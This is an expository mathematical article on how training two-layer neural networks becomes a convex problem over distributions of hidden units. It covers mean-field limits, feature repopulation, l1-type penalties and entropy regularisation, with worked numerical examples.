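# Two-layer neural networks as convex optimisation over distributions of hidden features, and when training reaches the global optimum

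## Why is training a two-layer network not a convex problem?

A two-layer neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit applies the same non-linear formula to the input, with its own adjustable numbers, called weights, and the network outputs a weighted average of the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The standard method moves the weights downhill on a measure of error. In general, it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest error, because the error is not a convex function of the weights. The error can have flat points, and valleys that are not the lowest one. Wide networks, which have many units, still usually train well. Since the 1990s, theorists have developed one explanation by describing the network with the distribution of its units instead of a list of weights. The training problem is convex in that description.

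### The network and what training minimises

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers. A network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ h(θⱼ, x), with j running from 1 to m.

Hidden unit j has input weights θⱼ, also called hidden weights, and an output weight uⱼ. Its feature is the function h(θⱼ, x) that it computes from the input x. A common choice is h(θ, x) = tanh(θ·x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The width m is the number of hidden units.

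Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) remark in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the factor 1/m can be absorbed into the definition of the unit. This doesn't change which functions the network can compute, but the factor does affect training. If the units' weights are independent draws from one distribution, the average over units converges to a definite value as m grows, by the law of large numbers. This infinite-width limit is called the mean-field limit. (A factor of 1/√m, also common, leads instead to the kernel regime, in which the weights barely move during training.) Under the 1/m scaling, each unit contributes only a 1/m share of the output, so the gradient of the error with respect to that unit's weights also shrinks like 1/m. Theorists multiply the step size by m to compensate, so that the units move at a speed that does not depend on the width.

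Suppose there are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. A loss L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) measures the error on one example; the squared error (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² is the simplest. Training minimises the average loss plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

Q(u, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ₁/2)(1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ² + (λ₂/2)(1/m) Σⱼ ‖θⱼ‖².

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, which lists the slope of Q with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a gradient estimated from a few randomly chosen examples. Both stop making progress at a stationary point, where every slope is zero. A global minimum is a point where Q takes its lowest possible value, while a local minimum is a point where Q is no higher than at any nearby point.

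A function F is convex if, for any two points a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

F((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)F(a) + tF(b).

The graph of a convex function F never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Suppose F has a lower value at b than at a. Along the segment from a to b, F stays on or below the straight line, so it starts to fall immediately, at a rate of at least F(a) − F(b), and a cannot be a stationary point. Every stationary point of a convex function is therefore a global minimum, so downhill steps cannot get stuck at a worse point.

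With the input weights θ fixed, f is linear in the output weights u, and a convex loss applied to a linear function is convex. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, note that the objective is convex in u but not in θ, so a point with zero gradient need not be a global optimum.

### One tanh unit

Take a single training example, the input x = 1 with target tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, and a network with one tanh unit and no weight decay. The objective is

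Q(u, θ) = (u tanh θ − 0.762)².

The weights (u, θ) = (1, 1) fit exactly. So do (−1, −1), because tanh(−1) = −tanh(1) and the two minus signs cancel. If Q were convex, the midpoint (0, 0) would also fit exactly, but there the network outputs 0 and the squared error is 0.762² ≈ 0.58.

The midpoint is also stationary. The two slopes are

∂Q/∂u = 2(u tanh θ − 0.762) tanh θ,
∂Q/∂θ = 2(u tanh θ − 0.762) u (1 − tanh² θ),

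and at (0, 0) the first vanishes because tanh θ = 0, the second because u = 0. Gradient descent that starts there never moves, although the error is far from its minimum. The point is a saddle, not a local minimum. If u and θ grow together with the same sign, the output rises towards the target and the error falls; if they grow with opposite signs the error rises. Only a thin curve of starting points leads into the saddle, so a random start will almost surely miss it.

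Multiplying one trainable weight by another is enough to make the problem non-convex, even without a non-linear activation. If we replace tanh θ with θ, the error becomes (uθ − 0.762)², which still has two separate families of exact solutions with a saddle between them. The non-convexity is often attributed to the non-linear activation, for instance in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022), but the activation is only part of the cause.

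Weight decay does not remove the non-convexity either. Flipping the sign of both weights changes neither the penalties nor the output, so minima come in pairs with (0, 0) at their midpoint. The second derivatives show that (0, 0) remains a saddle as long as λ₁λ₂ is below 4 × 0.58 ≈ 2.32. Above that value, the penalties are strong enough to make (0, 0) the global minimum, and the trained network's output does not depend on its input.

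The objective also remains non-convex when units are added. Swapping two hidden units does not change the function the network computes, so every set of weights has up to m! equally good rearrangements. Averaging the weights over all of them gives a network with m identical units, which a single unit could replace. If Q were convex, this averaged network would be at least as good as the original, so one unit would always do as well as a thousand, which is false.

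### Why wide networks train anyway

The saddle in the tanh example is easy to avoid, but a local minimum can trap gradient descent. Suppose a single tanh unit has its output weight fixed at 1 and is trained on two examples: x = 1 with target 0.9, and x = 10 with target −1. No value of θ fits both. The average squared error is lowest at θ ≈ −0.1, where it is about 0.53. There is also a local minimum at θ ≈ 1.47, where the unit fits the first example perfectly and misses the second by 2, for an average error of 2.0. The error rises to about 2.2 between the two minima. Gradient descent that starts at θ = 1 with small steps goes to 1.47 and stays there.

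Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden note in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (2018) that, for networks in general, nothing guarantees in advance that gradient descent reaches the global minimum, or even a local minimum of nearly the same value. Computer scientists had also proved worst-case hardness results, which *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) reviews. Networks of depth two can represent intersections of half-spaces, and a reduction from graph colouring shows that fitting these intersections is computationally hard. This rules out any theorem that guarantees fast training for every two-layer network and every dataset, though training may still be easy on the data people actually have.

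In practice, however, Fang, Dong and Zhang report in their 2020 survey that networks train reliably from random starting weights with the help of tricks such as dropout and batch normalisation. They also report that two different random starts usually give similar predictions on test data, and that networks with many hidden units are the easiest to train. Convex problems behave this way, whereas in a generic non-convex problem different starts would lead to different local minima.

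Two units with input weights 1 and 0.1 can exactly fit the two examples that one unit could not, using output weights of about 3.27 and −6.92. The problem is convex in the output weights, so gradient descent on those alone will find them. The same holds for any n examples once the network has n units whose features are linearly independent on the data. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments consistent with this, in which networks with more weights than examples could fit any data, however noisy.

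This explains low training error but little else. The same explanation would hold if the input weights stayed at their random starting values, whereas real networks adjust them and, on tasks such as image classification, perform better as a result. It also doesn't explain why separate runs agree when there are many exact fits, some of which predict badly on new data.

*Convex Neural Networks* (Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, 2006) starts from a conjecture, which it calls unproven and based on anecdotal experience, that large networks are insensitive to their random starting weights. The argument is that a local minimum has to curve upwards in every direction, and with very many units it seems implausible that changing none of them would reduce the loss. This intuition is reasonable, but it fails when all m units start with identical weights. They then receive identical gradients and stay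 identical, so a network of any width behaves like a single unit and can stop wherever a single unit stops. If width helps, it must be because the units start out spread over many different weights, and a theory has to include that condition.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, at widths of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000. Histograms of the trained output weights were nearly identical for the three largest widths, even though individual weights can't be matched one to one between networks of different sizes. This suggests that a theory of these networks should describe the distribution of weights rather than individual weights, although the experiment used only one dataset and the histograms cover only the output weights.

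A probability density p(θ, u) can describe how the weights are distributed across hidden units. It is a non-negative function that integrates to one over all θ and u, and its integral over a region is the share of units with weights in that region. A finite network is a set of m points, each with share 1/m, which a density can approximate when m is large. Given two densities p and q, the mixture (1 − t)p + tq describes a population in which a share 1 − t of the units follows p and a share t follows q.

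Mixing two populations of units is different from averaging their weights. In the tanh example, suppose half of the units are at (1, 1) and the other half are at (−1, −1). The network outputs ½ tanh(1) + ½ (−1) tanh(−1) ≈ 0.762, which is still an exact fit, whereas averaging the weights gave 0. The convex reformulation comes from mixing populations instead of averaging weights.

### Where the idea came from

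The idea is older than the current interest in wide networks. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1996), in *Efficient agnostic learning of neural networks with bounded fan-in*, studied two-layer networks with an unlimited number of hidden units and a bound on the sum of the absolute output weights. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Learning and Single Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (1996), explains why the number is unlimited. Networks of unbounded size form a convex class of functions, but networks of a fixed size do not, because the average of two of them generally needs twice as many units. Ten years later Bengio and colleagues made the training problem itself convex. They considered a network that contains every possible hidden unit, which leaves only the output weights to learn, and showed that a penalty on the absolute size of those weights leaves a finite number of units in use (at most n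 + 1 for one common loss). Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to rectified linear units, which output max(z, 0), and worked out how well such networks predict on new data. All three lines of work build the network by adding units one at a time, and finding the best unit to add is a non-convex problem. Bach looked for a polynomial-time way around it and did not find one.

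In 2018 four groups turned to ordinary gradient descent, the method used in practice, and derived an equation for how the distribution of hidden units moves during training. The groups were Mei and colleagues; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; and Chizat and Bach, in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*. Mei and colleagues credit the convexity to the 1996 and 2006 work. The approach is called mean-field after a technique in physics, where each particle in a large crowd responds to the average effect of all the others. Here the particles are hidden units, and the forces on them come from the loss. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations*, argued that neither the mean-field work nor the kernel theory explained how a network comes to have useful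 features. Their framework, neural feature repopulation, separates the function a network computes from the distribution of features it uses to compute it, and regularisation determines that distribution. They present it as the first theory to explain the success of two-layer networks satisfactorily. Their theorems do not support so strong a claim, because they concern the limit of infinitely many units and leave the question of finite width largely open.

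## How does the problem become convex over a distribution of hidden units?

The convex reformulation describes a network by the share of hidden units at each setting of the weights, and treats those shares, instead of the weights, as the unknowns of the training problem. It relies on the fact that mixing two populations of hidden units mixes their outputs in the same proportions.

### From a list of weights to a distribution

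Call the density p(θ, u) of hidden units over the weights the joint distribution. The average over units becomes an integral:

f(x; p) = ∫ u h(θ, x) p(θ, u) dθ du.

If a share t of the units in a population p gives way to units from another population q, the output becomes

f(x; (1 − t)p + tq) = (1 − t) f(x; p) + t f(x; q).

The output is therefore linear in p, however non-linear the activation is. In the original problem, θ is an unknown that affects the output through the non-linear function h. In the new problem, each θ labels a fixed feature, and only the share of units at that θ changes.

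With the entropy strength λ₃ set to zero, the training objective is

Q(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; p), yᵢ) + ∫ [(λ₁/2)u² + (λ₂/2)‖θ‖²] p(θ, u) dθ du.

If the loss L is convex in the network's output, then for each example

L((1 − t)f_p + t f_q, y) ≤ (1 − t) L(f_p, y) + t L(f_q, y),

where f_p and f_q are the outputs of the two populations. The weight-decay term is an average over units, so it is exactly linear in p. Adding the two parts gives Q((1 − t)p + tq) ≤ (1 − t)Q(p) + tQ(q), which is the definition of convexity. The argument uses nothing about h except that the integrals are finite. Chizat and Bach call this kind of construction lifting, because the output weight becomes one more coordinate of a unit's position, on the same footing as the input weights.

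In the tanh example, every mixture of units at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fits exactly, not just the half-and-half one. With a share t of the units at (−1, −1), the output is (1 − t) tanh(1) + t(−1) tanh(−1), which equals tanh(1) for every t. The weight penalty doesn't depend on t either.

The saddle at (0, 0) disappears in this description. If all units start at (0, 0) and a share t is transferred to (1, 1), the output is 0.762t and the squared error is 0.58(1 − t)², which falls as soon as t rises above 0.

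In the two-example problem with output weights fixed at 1, gradient descent trapped a single unit at a local minimum, θ ≈ 1.47, with an average squared error of 2.0. This point is no longer a local minimum for a distribution of units. If all the units start there and a share t moves to θ = −0.1, the outputs become about 0.9 − t on the input x = 1 and 1 − 1.76t on x = 10, against targets of 0.9 and −1. The error falls as soon as any units move and reaches its lowest value on this path, about 0.49, when 86 per cent of them have moved. This is lower than the best single unit's error of 0.53 because the mixture can average two different features.

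These transfers move units from one weight setting to another without passing through the settings in between. Gradient descent cannot do that, so convexity in p does not by itself show that gradient descent avoids the trap.

### Separating the features from the output weights

The joint distribution treats input and output weights alike, and this hides something useful. Among units with the same input weights, only the average output weight affects what the network computes. Write

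ρ(θ) = ∫ p(θ, u) du  and  ω(θ) = (1/ρ(θ)) ∫ u p(θ, u) du

for the feature distribution and the output-weight function. Then

f(x) = ∫ h(θ, x) ω(θ) ρ(θ) dθ.

The penalty on output weights depends on their variance as well as their average, because the mean of u² among units at θ is ω(θ)² plus the variance of u there. Variance raises the penalty without changing f, so when λ₃ = 0 and λ₁ > 0, all units with the same input weights have the same output weight in an optimal network. The penalty is then (λ₁/2)∫ω²ρ dθ.

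The pair (ω, ρ) looks like the natural set of unknowns, since it separates what the features are from how the output layer combines them. However, it brings the non-convexity back. The output now contains the product ωρ, and the penalty contains ω²ρ. At a single θ, the second derivatives of ω²ρ are 2ρ with respect to ω, 0 with respect to ρ, and 2ω for the mixed term. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has determinant

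2ρ · 0 − (2ω)² = −4ω²,

which is negative whenever ω ≠ 0. A convex function of two variables never has a negative determinant, so ω²ρ is not jointly convex.

At a fixed θ, the settings (ω, ρ) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give ωρ = 1, so the network computes the same function. (Here ρ is a density, so it can exceed 1.) Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), where ωρ is about 1.56 and the function is different. The penalty ω²ρ is 2 at one end and 0.5 at the other, an average of 1.25, but it is about 1.95 at the midpoint, so it is not jointly convex in ω and ρ.

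Fang and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on two-layer networks, work instead with the signed weight density μ(θ) = ω(θ)ρ(θ). The output becomes f(x) = ∫ h(θ, x) μ(θ) dθ, which is linear in μ and doesn't mention ρ at all. Since ω = μ/ρ, the penalty ω²ρ becomes μ²/ρ, and the objective is

Q(μ, ρ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(∫ h(θ, xᵢ) μ(θ) dθ, yᵢ) + (λ₁/2) ∫ μ²/ρ dθ + (λ₂/2) ∫ ‖θ‖² ρ dθ.

Where ρ is zero, μ must also be zero, because a non-zero output weight density with no units would have an infinite penalty. At those points the ratio counts as 0.

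The second derivatives of μ²/ρ are 2/ρ, 2μ²/ρ³ and, for the mixed term, −2μ/ρ². The determinant is now

(2/ρ)(2μ²/ρ³) − (2μ/ρ²)² = 0.

The Hessian of μ²/ρ has non-negative diagonal entries and zero determinant, so μ²/ρ is jointly convex in μ and ρ, but not strictly convex. Scaling μ and ρ by the same factor scales μ²/ρ by that factor, so the function is linear along any ray from the origin. Moving along such a ray adds or removes units without changing their output weight.

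A second proof, without derivatives, starts from the expression 2wμ − w²ρ, which is linear in (μ, ρ) for each fixed number w. Its maximum over w is μ²/ρ, reached at w = μ/ρ. A maximum of linear functions is always convex, so μ²/ρ is convex in (μ, ρ). *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (Barboni, Peyré and Vialard, 2025) uses this argument more generally, for any penalty on the output weights that is non-negative, strictly convex and grows faster than linearly.

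In the new variables, the two settings above are (μ, ρ) = (1, ½) and (1, 2), with midpoint (1, 1.25). The midpoint gives the same function, and its penalty is 0.8, below the two settings' average penalty of 1.25.

The substitution works because ρ(θ) = ∫ p du and μ(θ) = ∫ u p du are both linear in p, so when two populations mix, their values of ρ and μ mix in the same proportions. The average output weight ω does not, because it is the ratio μ/ρ. For example, a group of 10 units with mean output weight 5 and a group of 90 units with mean 1 have a combined mean of 1.4, whereas the average of 5 and 1 is 3.

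### Repopulation: changing the features without changing the function

The central observation of neural feature repopulation is that, with μ fixed, the loss is fixed and ρ appears only in the regulariser. Many different feature distributions can represent the same function, and only the penalty distinguishes between them.

The mechanism is importance weighting, a standard device from sampling theory: draw some items more often, and count each draw for less. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Convex Formulation of Overparameterized Deep Neural Networks*, first present it for a finite network. Give unit j an importance qⱼ > 0, with the importances averaging to 1. Divide its output weight by qⱼ and count the unit qⱼ times. The output

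(1/m) Σⱼ qⱼ (uⱼ/qⱼ) h(θⱼ, x)

does not depend on the importances, because they cancel. The penalty does, because one factor of qⱼ survives:

(1/m) Σⱼ qⱼ (uⱼ/qⱼ)² = (1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ²/qⱼ.

Consider a problem with only two available features, A and B, and two training examples. Feature A equals 1 on the first example and 0 on the second, and feature B the reverse. The targets are 3 and 1, so μ = (3, 1) fits both exactly. A network with four units could carry this μ with two copies of A, each with output weight 6, and two copies of B, each with output weight 2. The average over units gives (6 + 6)/4 = 3 and (2 + 2)/4 = 1, as required. The feature distribution is ρ = (½, ½), and the mean squared output weight is

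9/½ + 1/½ = 18 + 2 = 20.

Changing one of the B units into an A unit gives ρ = (¾, ¼). With all four output weights set to 4, the output is still 3A + B, but the mean squared output weight falls to 12 + 4 = 16. The importances are q = 1.5 for each A unit and q = 0.5 for each B unit. Shifting ρ further, to (0.9, 0.1), raises the mean squared output weight back to 10 + 10 = 20 for the same output.

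Reweighting can change how many units carry a feature, but it cannot create a feature that no unit has. The theorem in the same paper therefore requires the old and new distributions to be positive on the same regions. This condition is mild in a very wide network with random starting weights, since almost every region contains some units. It is very restrictive in a network of four units, where new features have to come from moving the input weights.

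The separation also suggests a training method, which Fang, Gu and colleagues propose as an addition to stochastic gradient descent. The method improves the output weights with ρ fixed, then holds the function fixed and chooses the ρ with the lowest penalty. The second step cannot raise the loss, because the loss does not depend on ρ when the function is fixed. In the finite version, they alternate ordinary training with resampling the units in proportion to their importances, and they report that this lowers the training objective, particularly the regulariser.

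Their main purpose was to go beyond two layers, where the lift fails. A unit in a second hidden layer applies an activation to an average over the first layer, so the output is no longer linear in the distribution of first-layer units. If the next layer's incoming weights absorb the change, repopulation still moves the first-layer distribution out of the loss and into the regulariser. The whole objective then becomes convex for a particular regulariser, which penalises each lower-layer unit by the square of its mean absolute outgoing weight. For ordinary weight decay, the paper has the weaker result that there are no bad local minima over the feature distributions when the function is held fixed. The authors also warn that they have not stated some of the analysis with complete rigour.

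### Which feature distribution is cheapest?

For a given μ, the best ρ has a closed form. Set λ₂ = 0 first. Write |μ| as the product of |μ|/√ρ and √ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the square of an integral of a product by the product of the integrals of the squares, gives

(∫ |μ| dθ)² ≤ (∫ μ²/ρ dθ)(∫ ρ dθ) = ∫ μ²/ρ dθ,

since ρ integrates to 1. Equality holds when the two factors are proportional, that is, when ρ is proportional to |μ|. The cheapest feature distribution is therefore

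ρ(θ) = |μ(θ)| / ∫ |μ| dθ,

and the penalty at that distribution is (∫|μ|)², the square of the total variation of μ. In the example, |μ| = (3, 1) gives ρ = (¾, ¼) and a penalty of (3 + 1)² = 16. Every unit has an output weight of the same size, ∫|μ|, which is 4 in the example. An important feature gets more units, not larger weights.

The cost of a poor match is also exact. The calculation of Barboni and colleagues gives

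∫ μ²/ρ dθ = (∫|μ| dθ)² (1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, ∫(ρ* − ρ)²/ρ dθ, between the best distribution ρ* and the actual one. In the example, the uniform distribution has χ² = ¼, which gives 16 × 1.25 = 20. How this penalty relates to the number of units that a finite network needs is a question about the quality of the learned features.

After this minimisation the objective depends on μ alone:

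(1/n) Σᵢ L(∫ h(θ, xᵢ) μ(θ) dθ, yᵢ) + (λ₁/2)(∫ |μ| dθ)².

The penalty on squared output weights has become an ℓ1-type penalty, on the square of the total absolute weight ∫|μ|. Without the square, this is the convex problem that Bengio and colleagues posed in 2006. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (Wang, Mousavi-Hosseini and Chizat, 2024) shows that the squared and unsquared problems have the same family of solutions as the penalty strength varies. A solution μ of the squared problem with strength λ₁ also solves the unsquared problem with strength λ₁∫|μ|.

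An ℓ1 penalty shrinks the solution differently from a squared one. In the two-feature problem with squared loss and λ₁ = 0.1, if the features keep their uniform distribution, the penalty is a squared penalty on μ. The optimum is then μ = (2.5, 0.83), with each target divided by 1.2. If ρ adapts, the optimum is μ = (2.67, 0.67), with a share 0.8 of the units on A. Each component is now 1/3 less than its target, and the objective is 0.67 instead of 0.83.

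At λ₁ = 0.5 the adaptive network drops B and puts every unit on A, with μ = (2, 0). The network with fixed features keeps B however strong the penalty is. With a fixed feature distribution, the squared penalty turns the network into a kernel method, a linear model in a predetermined set of features, so the network can select features only if ρ can change.

The assumption λ₂ = 0 matters. With weight decay on the input weights, each unit at θ carries an extra cost (λ₂/2)‖θ‖², and the cheapest distribution becomes

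ρ(θ) = √λ₁ |μ(θ)| / √(c + λ₂‖θ‖²),

where the constant c ≥ 0 makes ρ integrate to 1. Features with large input weights receive fewer units, and each of those units has a larger output weight to compensate. Sometimes the formula leaves units over even at c = 0. The surplus then sits at θ = 0 with zero output weight and costs nothing. The simple rule that ρ is proportional to |μ| holds approximately where λ₂‖θ‖² is small compared with c, which is why Fang and colleagues' 2019 result about learned features concerns the case in which λ₂ is much smaller than λ₁. They say that a network trained with squared penalties then in effect tries to solve an ℓ1-regularised problem.

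### Eliminating the output weights instead

The minimisation can go in the other order. Fix the feature distribution ρ and choose the best μ for it, then treat the result as a function of ρ:

J(ρ) = min over μ of Q(μ, ρ).

J is convex because Q is jointly convex in (μ, ρ). Take two feature distributions, each with its own best μ. If we mix the distributions and mix the two μ's in the same proportions, the objective is no higher than the average of the two original values, weighted in those proportions. The best μ for the mixed distribution does at least as well. Barboni and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both prove convexity this way. The argument fails in the original variables because Q is not jointly convex in (ω, ρ), but J is still convex because eliminating ω gives the same function as eliminating μ.

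For squared loss, J has an explicit formula. Let K be the n × n matrix with entries

Kᵢₖ = ∫ h(θ, xᵢ) h(θ, xₖ) ρ(θ) dθ,

which records how similar examples i and k look to the features in ρ. With ρ fixed, the output weights solve a ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a squared penalty, and its lowest value is

J(ρ) = (λ₁/2) yᵀ (K + (nλ₁/2) I)⁻¹ y  (with λ₂ = 0),

where y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix. The matrix K is linear in ρ, and yᵀM⁻¹y is a convex function of a positive definite matrix M, which confirms the convexity directly. Choosing ρ amounts to choosing the best kernel among all weighted averages of simple ones, a problem that machine-learning researchers studied in the early 2000s as multiple kernel learning.

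In the two-feature problem, if a share r of the units has feature A, the formula becomes

J(r) = (λ₁/2) [9/(r + λ₁) + 1/(1 − r + λ₁)].

At λ₁ = 0.1 the expression is lowest at r = 0.8, where it equals 0.67, the same share and objective as before. As λ₁ tends to 0, the bracket tends to 9/r + 1/(1 − r), the penalty for representing μ = (3, 1) exactly. This penalty is smallest at r = ¾, where it equals 16.

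If the output weights learn much faster than the input weights, they stay near their best values for the current features, so training the input weights in effect decreases J. Wang and colleagues call the problem over ρ the bilevel form, because it has one minimisation inside another, and compare it with the lifted form over (u, θ). Eliminating the output weights makes each step take more computation, but it improves the guarantees for training with noise.

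### Weight decay on ReLU units

Rectified linear units, which compute h(θ, x) = max(θ·x, 0), also lead to an ℓ1-type penalty, but in a different way that does not require changing the number of units. If c > 0, then h(cθ, x) = c h(θ, x), so a unit with weights (u, θ) makes the same contribution as one with weights (u/c, cθ). *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) points out that the same function can therefore be written with arbitrarily large weights. When a best-fitting network exists, adding weight decay and letting its strength go to zero selects the best-fitting networks with the smallest weights.

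Because ReLU units can be rescaled, weight decay must apply to both layers unless θ is bounded. With λ₂ = 0, scaling up the input weights and scaling down the output weights to match would push the penalty towards zero without changing the network's function. Restricting θ to the unit sphere, as Wang and colleagues do, prevents this.

With decay on both layers, the arithmetic mean of two non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so each unit pays

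(λ₁/2)u² + (λ₂/2)‖θ‖² ≥ √(λ₁λ₂) |u| ‖θ‖,

and equality holds when √λ₁|u| = √λ₂‖θ‖. Rescaling changes the left side but not the right, so every unit with a non-zero contribution can reach equality. Suppose λ₁ = λ₂ = λ, and a unit has u = 4 and ‖θ‖ = 1. It pays 8.5λ. Rescaled to u = 2 and ‖θ‖ = 2, it contributes the same output and pays 4λ, the least possible. Summing over units, weight decay amounts to

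√(λ₁λ₂) (1/m) Σⱼ |uⱼ| ‖θⱼ‖,

which is an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights once every input weight vector has length 1.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proved this equivalence for finite networks with equal decay on both layers and connected it to the infinite convex network of Bengio and colleagues. That network has an optimal solution with at most n + 1 units, so a network with more than n units, trained with weight decay, has the same optimum as the infinite one. The result concerns the best achievable objective, which gradient descent may not reach.

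The appendix of *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) extends the equivalence to infinite width by showing that two definitions of a function's size, one from weight decay and one from total variation, agree up to a constant. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) derives an exact convex program from the ℓ1 form. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026), the same quantity appears as the path norm, the sum of |uⱼ|‖θⱼ‖ over units. Its smallest value over all finite networks that compute a function equals the smallest total variation.

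The power is 1 because both penalties are squares. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) treats the general case, in which the penalty is |u|ᵃ/a on the output weight u and, on the input weights, their size raised to the power b, divided by b. When the two layers are balanced, the total penalty grows as the unit's contribution raised to the power ab/(a + b). Squares on both layers give 4/4 = 1, the smallest power for which the penalty is convex. Absolute values on both layers (a = b = 1) give the power ½, and the problem is not convex in μ.

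Neyshabur and colleagues arrived at the ℓ1 penalty while trying to explain an experimental result. On MNIST, with images shrunk to 100 pixels, 32 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error, but the test error kept falling as they added more. Something other than the number of units therefore had to be preventing overfitting. They suggested that training is implicitly biased towards functions with small total weight, for which infinite width does no harm. Their theorem shows that explicit weight decay produces such a bias. But most of their experiments used no weight decay, and when they added it, the test error improved only slightly and still fell as the network grew, so it is a conjecture that the theorem explains the result.

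### What the convex forms share, and what convexity does not provide

The forms differ in their optimisation variables. The table shows what weight decay on the output weights becomes in each form, and whether the whole objective is convex.

| Unknowns | Output-weight penalty, apart from the factor λ₁/2 | Objective convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (uⱼ, θⱼ) of m units | (1/m) Σ uⱼ² | No |
| Joint distribution p | ∫ u² p | Yes |
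| Output-weight function ω and feature distribution ρ | ∫ ω² ρ | No |
| Signed weight density μ and feature distribution ρ | ∫ μ²/ρ | Yes |
| μ alone, with the best ρ | (total variation of μ)² | Yes |
| ρ alone, with the best μ | Part of J(ρ) | Yes |

When λ₂ = λ₃ = 0 and the input weights range over a bounded set such as the unit sphere, all four convex problems have the same lowest value, and a solution of any one yields solutions of the others. Given an optimal μ, we can choose ρ proportional to |μ| and give the unit at each θ an output weight with magnitude ∫|μ| and the sign of μ at θ. Given an optimal p, we can integrate out u to get ρ and μ.

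Convexity does not guarantee a unique solution. In the tanh example, every mixture of the units at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is equally good. The problem over μ can also have more than one solution, as *Two-layer neural networks with values in a Banach space* (2021) notes. Suppose features A and B agree on every training example. Then μ = (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give the same training outputs and the same penalty, but may give different predictions on a new input where A and B differ.

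ReLU units with decay on both layers leave even more freedom. Suppose A and B are two directions on the unit sphere and the network must have μ = (3, 1) on them. The lowest cost is 4√(λ₁λ₂) for any split of the units between A and B, because the units' scale can change instead of their number. Removing such ties requires a strictly convex term, such as entropy.

Convexity alone does not give a practical algorithm. Chizat and Bach describe the problem over signed measures as convex but hard, because the unknown has infinitely many dimensions. Restricting θ to a grid and solving for the share at each grid point gives a convex problem with finitely many unknowns. But with ten values for each input weight, the 100-pixel images of Neyshabur and colleagues would need 10¹⁰⁰ grid points. A finite network avoids the grid by adjusting the weights of its m units, but the objective is not convex in those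 weights.

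## Which regularisers make the optimum unique?

No penalty on the weights of individual units can make the objective strictly convex in p. Such a penalty is the average over units of a function r(θ, u), which for weight decay is r = (λ₁/2)u² + (λ₂/2)‖θ‖². It is therefore linear in p, and so not strictly convex. The same is true of a fourth-power penalty. The loss depends on p only through the network's outputs on the n training inputs, so if two distributions produce the same n outputs, the loss is constant on the segment between them and the whole objective is linear there.

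Entropy regularisation adds λ₃ ∫ p ln p dθ du to the objective, with λ₃ > 0. The function z ln z is strictly convex because its second derivative, 1/z, is positive for z > 0. Two distinct distributions have densities that differ on a region of positive volume, so the integral is strictly convex in p. The loss is convex and the weight decay is linear in p, so the whole objective is strictly convex too. If two distributions shared its lowest value, their midpoint would have a lower one, which is impossible. The objective therefore has at most one minimiser, however small λ₃ is.

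Other strictly convex functions of the density, such as ∫ p², would also make the optimum unique. Theorists use entropy because it corresponds to Gaussian noise in training.

### Why a minimiser exists

A strictly convex function may have no minimiser. For example, eˣ is strictly convex but gets ever closer to 0 without reaching it. Regularising with entropy but no weight decay also leaves the objective without a minimiser. If the units spread uniformly over a region of volume v, then ∫ p ln p = −ln v, which falls without limit as the region grows. If the region is symmetric in u, the network's output is always 0, so the loss stays constant as the region grows.

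Weight decay stops it. Let g be the Gaussian density in which u and the d coordinates of θ are independent with mean zero, u has variance λ₃/λ₁, and each coordinate of θ has variance λ₃/λ₂. The logarithm of g is −r/λ₃ plus a constant, so

∫ r p dθ du + λ₃ ∫ p ln p dθ du = λ₃ ∫ p ln(p/g) dθ du + C,

where C = −(λ₃/2) ln(2πλ₃/λ₁) − (dλ₃/2) ln(2πλ₃/λ₂) does not depend on p. The integral on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from g, or KL(p‖g) for short. It measures how far p is from g, is never negative, and is zero only when p = g. Weight decay and entropy together therefore pull the units towards one fixed Gaussian, with strength λ₃, while the loss pulls them towards weights that fit the data.

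Suppose the objective approaches its lowest possible value along a sequence of distributions. If the loss is bounded below, the divergence from g stays bounded along the sequence. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) uses the standard fact that the distributions within a given divergence of g form a compact set, so some subsequence converges. The divergence cannot jump upwards in the limit. If the loss is also continuous along the sequence, the limit attains the lowest value.

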